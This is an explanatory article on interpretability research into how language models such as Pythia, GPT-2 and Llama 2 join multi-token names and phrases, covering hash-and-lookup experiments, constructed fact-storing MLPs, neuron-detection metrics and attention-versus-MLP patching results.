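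Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, apart from a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5, partly due to a single neuron in layer 5 that responds to baseball players. The early layers therefore contain some information about sport, which rules out pure hashing. But the probe reached about 50% even on the plain sum, before any of the five MLPs, because some tokens indicate the sport on their own. If only one athlete in the data has a certain surname, the model may store that athlete's sport with the surname's token. Hashing would matter most for athletes with common names, and an average over all athletes could hide a sharper change for them.

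A pure hash would also treat known and unknown names alike. To test this, the team paired every single-token first name in their data with every single-token surname and compared the lengths of the MLPs' output vectors. The vectors were noticeably longer for real athletes than for made-up names. Some made-up names must belong to real people the model knows, but that would only shrink the difference. The results were similar in the reduced circuit, where the input is a plain sum, so the difference probably arises in the MLPs rather than in attention heads that favour familiar pairs.

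Known names produce longer output vectors as early as MLP 1, which the model hardly needs to tell sports apart. The team found that MLP 1 seems to help later attention heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete. So the length of an MLP's output may partly reflect something other than looking up the sport.

The last of these tests measured hashing more directly, by how far each layer breaks the additive structure of its input. Take two known names, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and let $f$ be the output of an MLP. If $f$ only added up a contribution from each token, the average of its outputs for these names would be the same as the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The four outputs would be the corners of a parallelogram, whose diagonals cross at their midpoints. The team measured the distance between the two midpoints and divided it by the distance to the midpoint for two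 arbitrary unknown names, $C$ and $D$:

$$\frac{\left|\,f(\text{M. Jordan}) + f(\text{T. Duncan}) - f(\text{M. Duncan}) - f(\text{T. Jordan})\,\right|}{\left|\,f(\text{M. Jordan}) + f(\text{T. Duncan}) - f(C) - f(D)\,\right|}$$

The result is 0 if the layer fully preserves the additive structure. It is close to 1 if the swapped names are no closer to the real ones than arbitrary names are, as would happen with an ideal hash.

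| What the team measured | How far the additive structure was broken |
|---|---|
| Output of most of the MLPs | 60–70%, slightly less for MLP 2 |
| Output of MLPs with shuffled weights | 20–40% |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | about 30% |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | about 50% |

Any non-linear layer breaks the additive structure to some extent, so 60% to 70% means little without the comparison with shuffled weights. The trained layers break the structure much more than the shuffled ones do, which suggests that the model has learned to do this. This difference also undermines the assumption that a random MLP would hash nearly as well as a trained one. Swapping tokens between unknown names instead of known ones gave about the same result, as expected of a hash that works on any name.

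The residual stream changes more slowly because each layer adds to it without erasing what is already there. After layer 6, about half of the additive structure remains, so later layers can still read that the first name is Michael. The experiment gives good evidence that the early layers separate names that share tokens, but it doesn't show that this is all they do or that the lookup depends on this separation.

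### What the experiments left standing

The Google DeepMind team concluded that the strong form of single-step detokenization is clearly false and that pure hash and lookup is also false. They found a partial version of hash and lookup plausible. In this version, the early layers mostly separate the names but also contain some information about sport, which the later layers greatly strengthen.

The team had reason to expect a mixture. Even if a model hashed names perfectly at some point in training, further training would tend to make known names stand out from the rest. But the partial version is very hard to refute, because it allows any amount of information about sport in the early layers and any gradual transition to the lookup. The team admitted that they had "mostly failed" at their ambitious goal of fully explaining how the neurons perform the lookup.

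They did establish that, in this model, the five layers work in sequence to some extent. The group view could still describe the neurons that join the tokens first. Neurons in MLP 2 that read the plain sum might work much like the "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, each responding to many names. The several-layer view adds that later neurons, which may be just as important for the answer, read the output of the early ones.

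The task also requires the model to recognize a name and then retrieve a fact about the person, and these steps may be separable. One layer might be enough to recognize the phrase "social security", for example, even if retrieving facts about pensions takes several more. None of the experiments on athletes separates recognition from retrieval, because the team judged success by whether the sport was correct.

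### Why the steps in between may mean nothing

The failure to explain the neurons may be due more to the task than to the methods. In a follow-up post, the Google DeepMind team argued that a model can look up facts without intermediate steps that people can understand.

The argument starts from the difference between memorisation and generalisation. In a pure memorisation task, you can learn nothing about new examples from the ones you have seen, except how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help you guess Donovan Mitchell's team. In a generalisation task, the examples follow rules that also apply to new cases.

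The team then distinguishes microfeatures, which identify one example or a few closely related ones (such as being Michael Jordan), from macrofeatures, which apply to many examples (such as having the first name George). In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature of the input helps with the answer, because if one did, the model could use it to generalise. Only microfeatures are useful, so any intermediate result the model computes must be some combination of them, and there is no reason for this combination to have a simpler description.

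To see what such a combination looks like, consider a neuron whose activation is 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete. We can describe it exactly as

$$3 \cdot \text{is\_LeBron\_James} + 1 \cdot \text{is\_Aaron\_Judge} + \dots$$

This makes the neuron a lookup table with one entry per athlete. An MLP layer's output is a sum of such tables, and training has adjusted them to add up to the right sport for almost everyone. We can describe any network this way if its set of inputs is finite. A neuron that detects vertical edges in images also has a much shorter description, "vertical edge", which we can use to predict its response to new images. The table may be the only description of a neuron in a pure memorisation task.

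Researchers usually explain a model's algorithm as a series of simple operations on meaningful intermediate values. If the argument is right, they can't explain pure memorisation this way. What each neuron contributes may still follow some pattern. For example, each neuron could be a weak classifier that is right slightly more often than chance. If the neurons' errors were unrelated, the sum of thousands of them would be reliable. But the team didn't know how to search for such patterns efficiently. Whenever they refuted one hypothesis, several similar ones remained, often harder to test.

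However, this argument makes uninterpretable neurons possible but not inevitable. "Is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature, yet it is easy to understand. If a model had one neuron for each athlete, its intermediate values would all have clear meanings, even though the task was pure memorisation. To expect uninterpretable neurons, one also has to assume that models mix many microfeatures in each neuron, perhaps because separate neurons would take up too much space.

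Few real tasks are pure memorisation either. English plurals mostly follow a rule, but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children". The team calls this memorisation with rules of thumb. The athlete task partly fits this description, since a surname or a name's cultural origin can hint at the sport. Many multi-token concepts are probably even further from pure memorisation. "Blood pressure" has a special meaning, but it is still related to blood and to pressure. A model could use those connections, and researchers could look for them in the intermediate layers.

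### Building the lookup by hand

Other researchers choose weights that make an MLP store a given set of facts, rather than trying to understand the weights of a trained model. Nichani, Lee and Bietti introduced an explicit construction of this kind in 2024, and Dugan, Garcia and colleagues improved on it in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025). Each fact links a key vector, such as one for a country, to a value vector, such as one for its capital. The MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value.

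There is a limit to how efficiently any model can do this. With $F$ keys and $V$ possible values, there are $V^F$ different sets of facts, so a model needs at least $F \log_2 V$ bits to be able to store any of them. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to

$$F \log V$$

Earlier studies found that trained language models store facts at roughly this rate. A design with one neuron per fact needs far more parameters, because each neuron has a weight for every dimension of the stream. Its parameter count grows in proportion to $F$ times the stream's width. With a million possible values and a stream of 2,560 dimensions, like that of Pythia 2.8B, it needs about 130 times as many parameters, ignoring constant factors. This supplies the missing step in the argument about memorisation, since pressure to store many facts strongly favours designs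 that don't give each fact its own neuron.

One of Dugan and colleagues' constructions works directly on pairs of items. It uses gated neurons, which multiply two scores, and gives each token its own dimension. Applied to names, the input is +1 in the current token's dimension, −1 in the previous token's dimension and 0 elsewhere. There is one neuron per token, and the gate score of neuron $p$ is simply the input in dimension $p$, passed through ReLU. For "Michael Jordan", only the "Jordan" neuron has an open gate. Its other score depends on the previous token, with a separate weight for each one:

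$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_p)\sum_q A_{pq}\,x_q$$

If the weight from "Michael" to the "Jordan" neuron is −1, multiplying it by the −1 in the input gives an output of 1, which could stand for basketball. The weight from "Tim" to the same neuron can be 0, so "Tim Jordan" gives 0. The layer can assign any number to any ordered pair of different tokens, with no false positives when names are swapped. A single layer of gated neurons can therefore look up pairs exactly, without a separate hashing stage.

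This design uses fewer neurons but not fewer parameters, since it needs a weight for every possible pair. It also needs as many dimensions as there are tokens, and a real stream has far fewer. Dugan and colleagues developed a more general version for keys that overlap. A layer of gated neurons turns each key into a short code, and a random linear map expands the code into an output closest to the right value. The length of the code only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of values. If the value vectors are reasonably spread out, the number of parameters grows at the optimal rate.

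The numbers in such a code have no meaning of their own, as expected from the argument about memorisation, but the overall design is easy to understand. Researchers may therefore be able to explain how a trained model organises its lookup even if they can't interpret any of its neurons.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, present a construction that is even closer to hash and lookup. Each neuron multiplies two scores whose weights are random, so the neurons' activations contain no facts and simply scramble the input. All the facts are in the output weights. To store a fact, one multiplies the right value vector by the activations for its key and adds the result to the output matrix. A query $z$ then retrieves, up to a scaling factor,

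$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot z)^2$$

where $k_i$ is the key of fact $i$ and $v_i$ is its value. With enough neurons, this formula is nearly exact.

Squaring the dot product separates names that share tokens. If the tokens' vectors are again at right angles and each name's vector is scaled to length 1, two names that share one token have a dot product of ½, which squaring reduces to ¼. If the MLP has stored that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, each name retrieves basketball with a strength of 1. "Michael Duncan" shares one token with each, so it retrieves basketball with a strength of ¼ + ¼ = ½. Without the square, it would get ½ + ½ = 1, the same as the real players.

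A single layer can thus hash names with its neurons and look them up with its output weights. But names that share a token still overlap by ¼, so four basketball players called Michael would together give "Michael Smith" a basketball score of 1, even if he plays baseball. A second layer that hashed the output of the first in the same way would reduce the overlap to 1/16. This may be one reason to use several layers, and it fits the finding that Pythia's residual stream becomes steadily less additive from layer 2 to layer 6, though that finding has many other possible explanations.

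Garcia and colleagues also calculate how many facts the construction can hold. For random keys and values, the right value beats every other by at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ is the width of the stream and $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the right fact, and the other term is interference from the rest. The margin stays positive as long as $F \log F$ is small enough compared with $md$. Since MLP layers usually have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, capacity grows almost with the square of the stream's width, much as in the rough calculation for phrases that share neurons.

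Limited capacity therefore probably doesn't force Pythia to use five layers for the athletes. Storing one of three sports for each of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits, and a single MLP layer in Pythia 2.8B has more than 50 million weights. But the layers also have to store a great deal else, and spreading the work across them may be easier to learn. Pythia also uses ordinary GELU neurons instead of gated ones. Dugan and colleagues show that their general construction can be adapted to ungated neurons with an arbitrarily small error, so this difference alone doesn't make several layers necessary.

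In a transformer, an MLP rarely receives exactly the key for which it stored a fact, because attention mixes in information from other tokens. Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer could use an MLP reliably only when the right value scored clearly higher than the others. Dugan and colleagues had already found that MLPs that packed in more facts were harder for the rest of the transformer to use. Having several layers might help, since later ones could correct small errors made by earlier ones, but neither team tested this because both used one-layer transformers.

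The theory is also least favourable for names that share a token, the case that matters most here, because their keys cluster together and clustering increases interference. Most of the tests used random keys, so they give little indication of how many two-token names such an MLP could hold.

Finally, trained MLPs need fewer parameters than the constructed ones. Dugan and colleagues' construction needs about 20 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same facts, or about 4 times as many if both of its parts are trained. The best version from Garcia and colleagues, which fits all the weights to the keys and values instead of leaving some random, needs about 6 to 10 times as many. Trained MLPs evidently store facts in some way that these designs don't yet capture.

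## What it shows when one neuron predicts a concept

All three views are consistent with single neurons that predict a concept well. A neuron that predicts "social security" could be the model's whole representation of the phrase, one of several neurons that together represent it, or a readout of what earlier layers have computed.

"Predict" also has two meanings. It can mean that an observer can guess from the neuron's activation whether a concept such as "social security" is already in the text. It can also mean that the neuron's output raises the probability of the concept's next token, as when a neuron that fires on "social" makes "security" more likely.

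In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both properties in Gemma 2 for sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens that its output vector promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt boosts them. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both.

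One feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. So the feature represents a token in the input but promotes a different one.

### The baseball neuron

A good example of the first sense comes from the athlete task in Pythia 2.8B. The Google DeepMind team found a neuron in layer 5, L5N6045, that tends to be more active on baseball players than on basketball or football players. As a detector of baseball players it has a ROC AUC of 89.3%. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of cases a detector catches against its rate of false alarms, at every possible threshold. It also has a simpler meaning:

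$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(a(\text{baseball player}) > a(\text{other athlete})\big)$$

If you pick one baseball player and one other athlete at random, the neuron is more active on the baseball player 89.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team had about 50,000 neurons to choose from, but luck can't explain the score. If every neuron ranked 1,500 athletes at random, a third of them baseball players, the best of the 50,000 would reach only about 57%.

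The neuron also affects the answer. The attention head in layer 16 that reads out the sport picks up its output, which raises the score for baseball and lowers the one for football. The team ablated the neuron in two ways and measured the model's loss on baseball players. If we take the loss to be the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer, it converts into a typical probability:

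| Output of the neuron | Loss on baseball players | Typical probability of "baseball" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.167 | 85% |
| Replaced with its average over all athletes | 0.284 | 75% |
| Replaced with zero | 0.559 | 57% |

Replacing the activation with its average removes what the neuron contributes about the particular athlete but leaves a fixed push towards baseball for every athlete. Replacing it with zero also removes the fixed push, which later layers may depend on. The middle row is therefore the better measure of how much information the neuron adds about an athlete. A fall from 85% to 75% is a lot for one neuron among tens of thousands, but most of the model's confidence remains, so other neurons must carry much of the same information.

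In part, the neuron amplifies the information that an athlete plays baseball when the stream already contains it. Its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its own output vector, while two random directions in Pythia's 2,560-dimensional stream would typically have about 0.02. The input weights also have a similarity of 0.22 with the direction through which the layer-16 head raises baseball in absolute terms, and 0.184 with the direction through which it raises baseball relative to the other sports. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* reports similar amplifying neurons in other models.

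To test whether the neuron only amplifies the baseball signal, the Google DeepMind team removed these three directions from its input weights and applied what was left to the stream. The AUC fell only from 88.7% (the team's baseline for this comparison, slightly below the neuron's own 89.3%) to 83%. The neuron therefore detects baseball players largely from something other than that signal. It could be recognizing particular names. But layers 2 to 4 may also have written the sport in another direction, in which case the neuron would still only be passing on their result.

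The team tried to separate these possibilities with an experiment that they later disowned. If the neuron looks up individuals, it should respond to information that is unique to each athlete. They took each athlete's residual stream vector, removed the component in the space spanned by the other 1,500 or so athletes' vectors, and applied the neuron to the remainder. The AUC was about 60%, clearly above chance. But this procedure doesn't necessarily remove everything the athletes share. If each baseball player's vector is a common baseball direction plus a lot of noise, the space spanned by the other vectors may miss part of the common direction. The neuron can then use the part that remains to score above chance, even if it doesn't look up individuals.

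Outside the list of athletes, the neuron also responded to text that wasn't clearly about baseball. In news articles, it was active in contexts related to baseball and, to some extent, other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team didn't investigate these cases, and "External" may have come from pages about baseball. A reader of their post suggested that "goal" makes sense for a neuron that suppresses American football, because goalkeeping belongs to soccer. The neuron probably doesn't detect only baseball, but a few examples aren't enough to be sure.

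Even a perfect baseball detector would not encode a player's name, because it would respond to every baseball player alike. The neuron is better evidence about how the model looks up a sport than about how it joins "Michael" and "Jordan". The Google DeepMind team expected neurons that amplify in this way to score poorly on non-linear excess, their measure of joining, because earlier neurons had already computed the AND.

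### Rare concepts and false alarms

The 89.3% was measured only on athletes' names, so it doesn't count false alarms in other text. When a concept is rare, these false alarms can outnumber the correct detections, even if the neuron seldom makes a mistake.

Suppose that a concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens. A neuron fires on 99% of its occurrences and on only 0.1% of all other tokens. In 100 million tokens of text, the counts are:

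| | Neuron fires | Neuron stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 990 | 10 |
| Concept absent | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |

Recall is the share of occurrences on which the neuron fires, here 99%. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings on which the concept is present, here 990 out of 100,989, or about 1%. If we guessed that the concept was present whenever the neuron fired, we would be wrong 99 times out of 100. For a concept with frequency $\pi$, a recall of $r$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the precision is

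$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

This neuron's false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000, for its precision to reach even 50%. Yet its ROC AUC is at least 98.9%. The AUC compares one positive example with one negative at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many more negatives than positives there are.

The mix of examples in a test can also hide the problem. Gurnee's team used 2,000 passages with each phrase and 8,000 without it. If our neuron had the same error rates on such a set, its precision would be 99.6%. This is one reason a neuron such as 70M.L1.N111 can separate a phrase from near misses almost perfectly and still fire mostly on unrelated text.

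AUC is nevertheless a common way to score these detectors, as the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checked it and 17 other measures. One test started with a concept that matched a neuron well and removed half of the concept's labels at random. The neuron then fired on about twice as much text as the remaining labels covered, so the score on a useful measure should fall.

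For a neuron that matches its concept exactly and fires on a fraction $p$ of all inputs, removing half the labels lowers the precision from 100% to 50%. The AUC, with the neuron's activation as the score and the concept as the label, becomes

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p/2}{1 - p/2} \approx 1 - \frac{p}{4}$$

If $p$ is one in 100,000, the AUC is still 99.9997%. On real neurons from vision and language models, this version of the AUC fell noticeably in only 53% of cases. F1, which combines precision and recall, did so in 94%. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend F1 and four other measures that passed both of their tests, including the area under the precision-recall curve. (They use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the neuron's firing as the truth and the concept as the prediction.)

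Their test is a reasonable model of a neuron that responds to several phrases. If a neuron responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", then "prime factors" describes only part of what makes it fire.

However, low precision does not necessarily cause the model to make errors. The false alarms may be weaker than the true detections, so a higher threshold would remove most of them. Or other neurons may filter them out, as in the group view. But low precision does mean that this neuron's firing is not, by itself, a reliable signal to later layers that the concept is present.

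### Neurons that predict the next token

In the second sense of "predict", a neuron's output matters more than what activates it. When a neuron with output vector $v$ has activation $a$, its direct effect on the score of token $t$ is proportional to

$$a\,(v \cdot u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score that token. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, use the term "next-token neuron" for a neuron whose output vector closely matches one token.

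An earlier example, which Neo helped to find in 2023, is a neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large that predicts " an", with the space in front. The prompt was a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When "lemon" replaced "apple", " a" became more likely than " an". Researchers measured how much the two runs differed in the model's preference for " an" over " a". Copying this neuron's activation from the apple run into the lemon run closed half of that gap. Copying the whole MLP layer's output closed 49%, so the rest of the layer had no net effect.

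The neuron's output vector also matches " an" better than it matches any other token. In about 10 million tokens of varied text, the more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was " an", and at the highest activations it always was. But " an" occurred about 12,000 times in that text and was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. The neuron's activation therefore predicts the model's output better than it predicts the next token in the text.

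This neuron clearly causes a particular output, but it doesn't encode a concept such as "apple", because "egg" and "umbrella" take the same article. An earlier part of the network must have used "apple", and the neuron converts the result into a choice between "a" and "an".

Neurons that finish a partly written word work similarly. In one of Anthropic's 2022 models, a neuron in a late layer fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely, which helps the model write "nappies", a word the tokenizer splits into "n", "app" and "ies". The model may well have represented the whole word before the neuron fired, since "n" alone gives little reason to expect "app". But the neuron fires on the first token, whereas a neuron that detects "nappies" in text could not fire until "ies".

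Neo and colleagues studied which attention heads activate such neurons. They took the 40 neurons in each of GPT-2 Large's last five layers whose output vectors best matched a token, and found the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, on which each was most active. For each prompt, they multiplied the output of every earlier attention head by the neuron's input weights to measure how much each head directly adds to the neuron's score. One head raises the score of the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". Two different heads raise the score of the "number" neuron, one in phrases like "peaked at number one" and the other in phrases like "passport number".

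So one output neuron can complete several phrases, which differ in the input the neuron receives from the attention heads. An observer who looked only at the "as" neuron couldn't tell "as early as" from "such as". The evidence for the heads' role is modest, though. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of when each head was active, and predictions from these explanations scored 0.575 on average, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Removing a head lowered the probability of the expected token more on prompts where the head was active, but the drop was small, perhaps because other heads do the same work or take over when one is missing.

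*Neurons in Large Language Models* reports 5,351 neurons in the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT that each fire on a small group of tokens, usually variants of one word, whatever comes before. One fires on "weather" and promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as the next word. Another fires on "school" and promotes "district". These neurons help the model write "weather patterns" and "school district", but they respond only to the first word.

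### Why "Tower" after "Eiffel" proves little

A model can continue "Eiffel" with "Tower" without representing the Eiffel Tower, because "Tower" is a very common word after "Eiffel". A table of which token usually follows which would produce the same continuation, and it contains nothing about Paris, iron or buildings.

Language models do contain something like this table. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest set of parameters that could predict the next token from the current token alone. They left each model's weights unchanged and trained a mask that sets some of them to zero. The mask was trained so that the model's predictions would match the real frequencies of token pairs, with a penalty for keeping many weights. The mask didn't apply to the embeddings, so these could contribute without penalty.

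In versions of Pythia and GPT-2 with up to about a billion parameters, Chang and Bergen found that subnetworks of about 10 million parameters were enough for the best match to token-pair frequencies, whatever the size of the model. They measured the match by correlating surprisals, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. The correlation was more than 0.95 for the best subnetworks and between 0.58 and 0.74 for the full models, which also use the rest of the text. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.96.

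The first MLP layer has the largest share of these parameters. In Pythia, this layer receives only the current token, so at "Eiffel" it could help predict "Tower" without any previous-token head or joined representation.

A trained mask can create a function that the full model doesn't use. Chang and Bergen even found such subnetworks in models with random weights, although these matched the frequencies less well. Their ablation is better evidence that a trained model uses its subnetwork. Removing the subnetwork made the model repeat one frequent token, while removing a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect. This shows that the subnetwork matters to the model's predictions in general, but not how much it contributes to predicting "Tower" after "Eiffel".

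Models may still represent a phrase before writing it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for evidence of this. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word at least two tokens later, and it must also cause the model to choose earlier words that fit. Being able to read the future word from the activations isn't enough. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead even though the model wouldn't need to plan.

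Hanna and Ameisen tested this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. They found the representations using transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from features that are mostly inactive. In Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, features for "accountant" are active before the model has written the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where it was needed. Where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. These effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features work largely through other features that promote "a" or "an".

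The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large may occupy the second of these positions, though nobody has traced the same path in that model. The Qwen result provides evidence that the neuron alone could not, because researchers intervened on the representation of the noun and saw the effect on the article. "Eiffel" followed by "Tower" doesn't allow the same test, because there is no word in between whose form depends on whether the model already represents the Eiffel Tower.

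This kind of planning also differs from encoding a concept that the model reads. Even if the model represents the Eiffel Tower at "Eiffel", the next word may be "Bridge", so the model still has to combine the two tokens at the second one to interpret the text correctly.

### What would show that a neuron encodes the concept

The most useful negative examples are near misses, which share one token with the concept, like those Gurnee's team used. For names, they should include swapped pairs. But near misses can't replace ordinary text. Suppose "security" occurs ten times in 100,000 tokens, once as part of "social security". The table compares three invented neurons that either fire or don't. Half of the near misses are "social" phrases and half are "security" phrases.

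| The neuron fires on | AUC, ordinary text | Precision, ordinary text | AUC, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| every "security" | over 99.99% | 10% | 75% |
| "social security" and 0.1% of unrelated text | 99.95% | 1% | 100% |
| "social security" only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The near misses reveal the first neuron's errors but none of the second's. Ordinary text reveals both neurons' errors if we measure precision as well as AUC. But a neuron that fires on every "Obama" would still have high precision for Barack Obama in most text, so we would need examples such as "Michelle Obama" to see that it ignores the first name.

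The corpus should also include many kinds of text, including text that activates the neuron only weakly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that a measure that normally passed their tests failed when half of the examples were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly. They also warn against relying only on examples that another model generates to fit a description, because these examples leave out other inputs that contain the concept.

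Similar shortcuts are possible when researchers judge a unit by its output. *From Input to Output* (2026) studies features of sparse autoencoders and describes an early score that rewarded a description for covering the tokens a feature promotes. A vague description could score well by covering all of them. A later version also subtracts points for tokens that the description covers but the feature suppresses.

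Researchers then have to show, by ablating the neuron, that the model uses it for the phrase. If the neuron encodes "social security", removing it should damage predictions that depend on the phrase, such as a mention of pensions later in the sentence, without affecting those that depend on "social worker" or "airport security". Researchers should run the same test on groups of neurons from the layer. If a group of five identifies the phrase much more precisely than the best single neuron, and removing the group does far more damage, then the single neuron was only part of the representation. They also need to compare the group with random groups of the same size, since removing any five neurons may do some harm.

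### A share of the code

A defender of single neurons can reply that this standard is too strict, because a neuron can make a real causal contribution without being the whole code, as the baseball neuron evidently does. Arora and colleagues also found that small sets of neurons can account for a model's behaviour about as well as similarly small sets of features from sparse autoencoders. Polysemanticity is no reason to ignore a neuron, and researchers who want to change a model's behaviour may not care whether they have found the whole code.

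The reply is right, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the neuron encodes the concept by itself. Establishing that claim with causal tests on one neuron is harder than it seems, as the earlier invented example of three shared neurons shows. Neurons A, B and C each output 0.5 on "social security", and a later neuron adds their activations with a bias of −1, so it also outputs 0.5.

| Intervention on neuron A | Sum of A, B and C | Output of the later neuron |
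|---|---|---|
| None, with "social security" in the text | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Set to 0, with "social security" in the text | 1.0 | 0 |
| Set to 1.5, with neither phrase in the text | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Removing A alone stops the later neuron from detecting the phrase, and amplifying A alone produces a false detection. By both tests, A looks like the "social security" neuron, but it is one of three neurons involved and fires just as strongly on "prime factors". To tell a shared neuron from a dedicated one, researchers would have to amplify it and check the effect on other phrases it responds to. In this example, setting A to 1.5 would also strengthen the signal for "prime factors".

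## Which component joins the tokens: evidence from patching

All three views rest on the assumption that attention only delivers the previous token and that the MLPs join the tokens. The athlete study supports this for names in one model, but an attention head could do part of the joining, for example by attending more strongly to a token that completes a familiar pair. In June 2026, Busigin and Pinter tested the assumption by patching attention and MLPs separately, first in Llama 2 7B and then in eleven other models. They count layers from zero, so their Layer 1 is the second of Llama's 32.

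### Words split on purpose

A patching experiment needs a measure of success. Nobody knows what vector a correctly joined "Michael Jordan" should produce, but "poor" is a single token in Llama 2, so the model's own vector for the intact word can serve as the reference. Busigin and Pinter replaced such words with two tokens, here "po" and "or", and measured what they call canonicity:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h_{\text{split}},\, h_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

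Each $h$ is the residual stream at the word's last token after Layer 30, the second-to-last layer. They chose this layer by checking how well the similarity at each depth tracks the model's behaviour. At Layer 30, canonicity has a rank correlation of −0.86 with the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In all twelve models, the correlation strengthens with depth, then weakens at the final layer, which reshapes the stream for the next prediction.

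Whether the model recovers a word depends heavily on where the cut falls:

| Word | Split that works | Canonicity | Split that fails | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shown" | "sh", "own" | 0.96 | "show", "n" | 0.29 |
| "median" | "med", "ian" | 0.92 | "media", "n" | 0.26 |
| "gender" | "g", "ender" | 0.98 | "ge", "nder" | 0.36 |

The split of "shown" that fails is the grammatical one, between the stem "show" and the ending "n". After these two tokens, the model's most likely continuation is "ights", as if the "n" were the start of "nights".

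Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that work with splits that fail, where the two splits in each pair share one token. They kept 12,663 pairs in which the two splits differ in canonicity by at least 0.30. The pairs divide about evenly between the following two kinds.

- In a pair with the same last token, such as "po|or" (which works) and "err|or" (which fails), the last position starts from the same embedding. Any later difference there must have come from the first token, and only attention can bring it.
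- In a pair with the same first token, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", attention brings nearly the same thing to the last position. The difference comes from the last token and from what the MLP does with it.

For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last token from the working run into the failing run. They then measured how far the failing run moved towards the intact version of the word that worked. If $c$ is the similarity to that intact word, the share of the gap closed is

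$$\frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failing}}}{c_{\text{working}} - c_{\text{failing}}}$$

The table gives averages for the two main patches, both in Layer 1. The control copies the same component's output from an unrelated word. The next-token rows show how often the model's top prediction matches its prediction after the intact word.

| | Failing split | Patched from an unrelated word | Patched from the working split | Working split |
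|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same last token, attention patched** | | | | |
| Similarity to the intact word | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Same next token | 3.5% | 3.9% | 27.6% | 60.4% |
| **Same first token, MLP patched** | | | | |
| Similarity to the intact word | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Same next token | 1.9% | 2.9% | 26.8% | 64.0% |

The attention patch closes 53% of the gap in similarity, and the MLP patch closes just over half. These figures can't be added together, because they come from different pairs and measure different things. Both patches also bring the model's predictions closer to those for the intact word, so canonicity matters for the model's output as well as for geometry.

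### What attention delivers

Patching Layer 1 attention closes 53% of the gap when the first tokens differ but only 1% when they are the same. Attention at this layer therefore carries information about the first token and almost nothing that depends on the last one. If its output represented the whole word, patching between "fo|lder" and "fo|od" should close more than 1% of the gap.

Three of the layer's heads carry most of the effect, through their values (what they copy) rather than their attention weights. The signal they write is small. Busigin and Pinter report a cosine of 0.053, where 1 would be perfect alignment and two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream would typically have about 0.016. So the 53% doesn't mean that attention supplies half of the word. The patch acts at Layer 1 and the similarity is measured at Layer 30, so the layers in between could build on the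 signal.

They also compared the outputs of these heads directly, using the 6,254 pairs with the same first token.

| Layer 1 output at the last token | Cosine, same first token | Cosine, different first token |
|---|---|---|
| All heads together | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

Head 27, which closes 17% of the gap by itself, writes in almost exactly the same direction whatever the last token is, as a sum of two vectors requires. Head 28 fits the sum less well.

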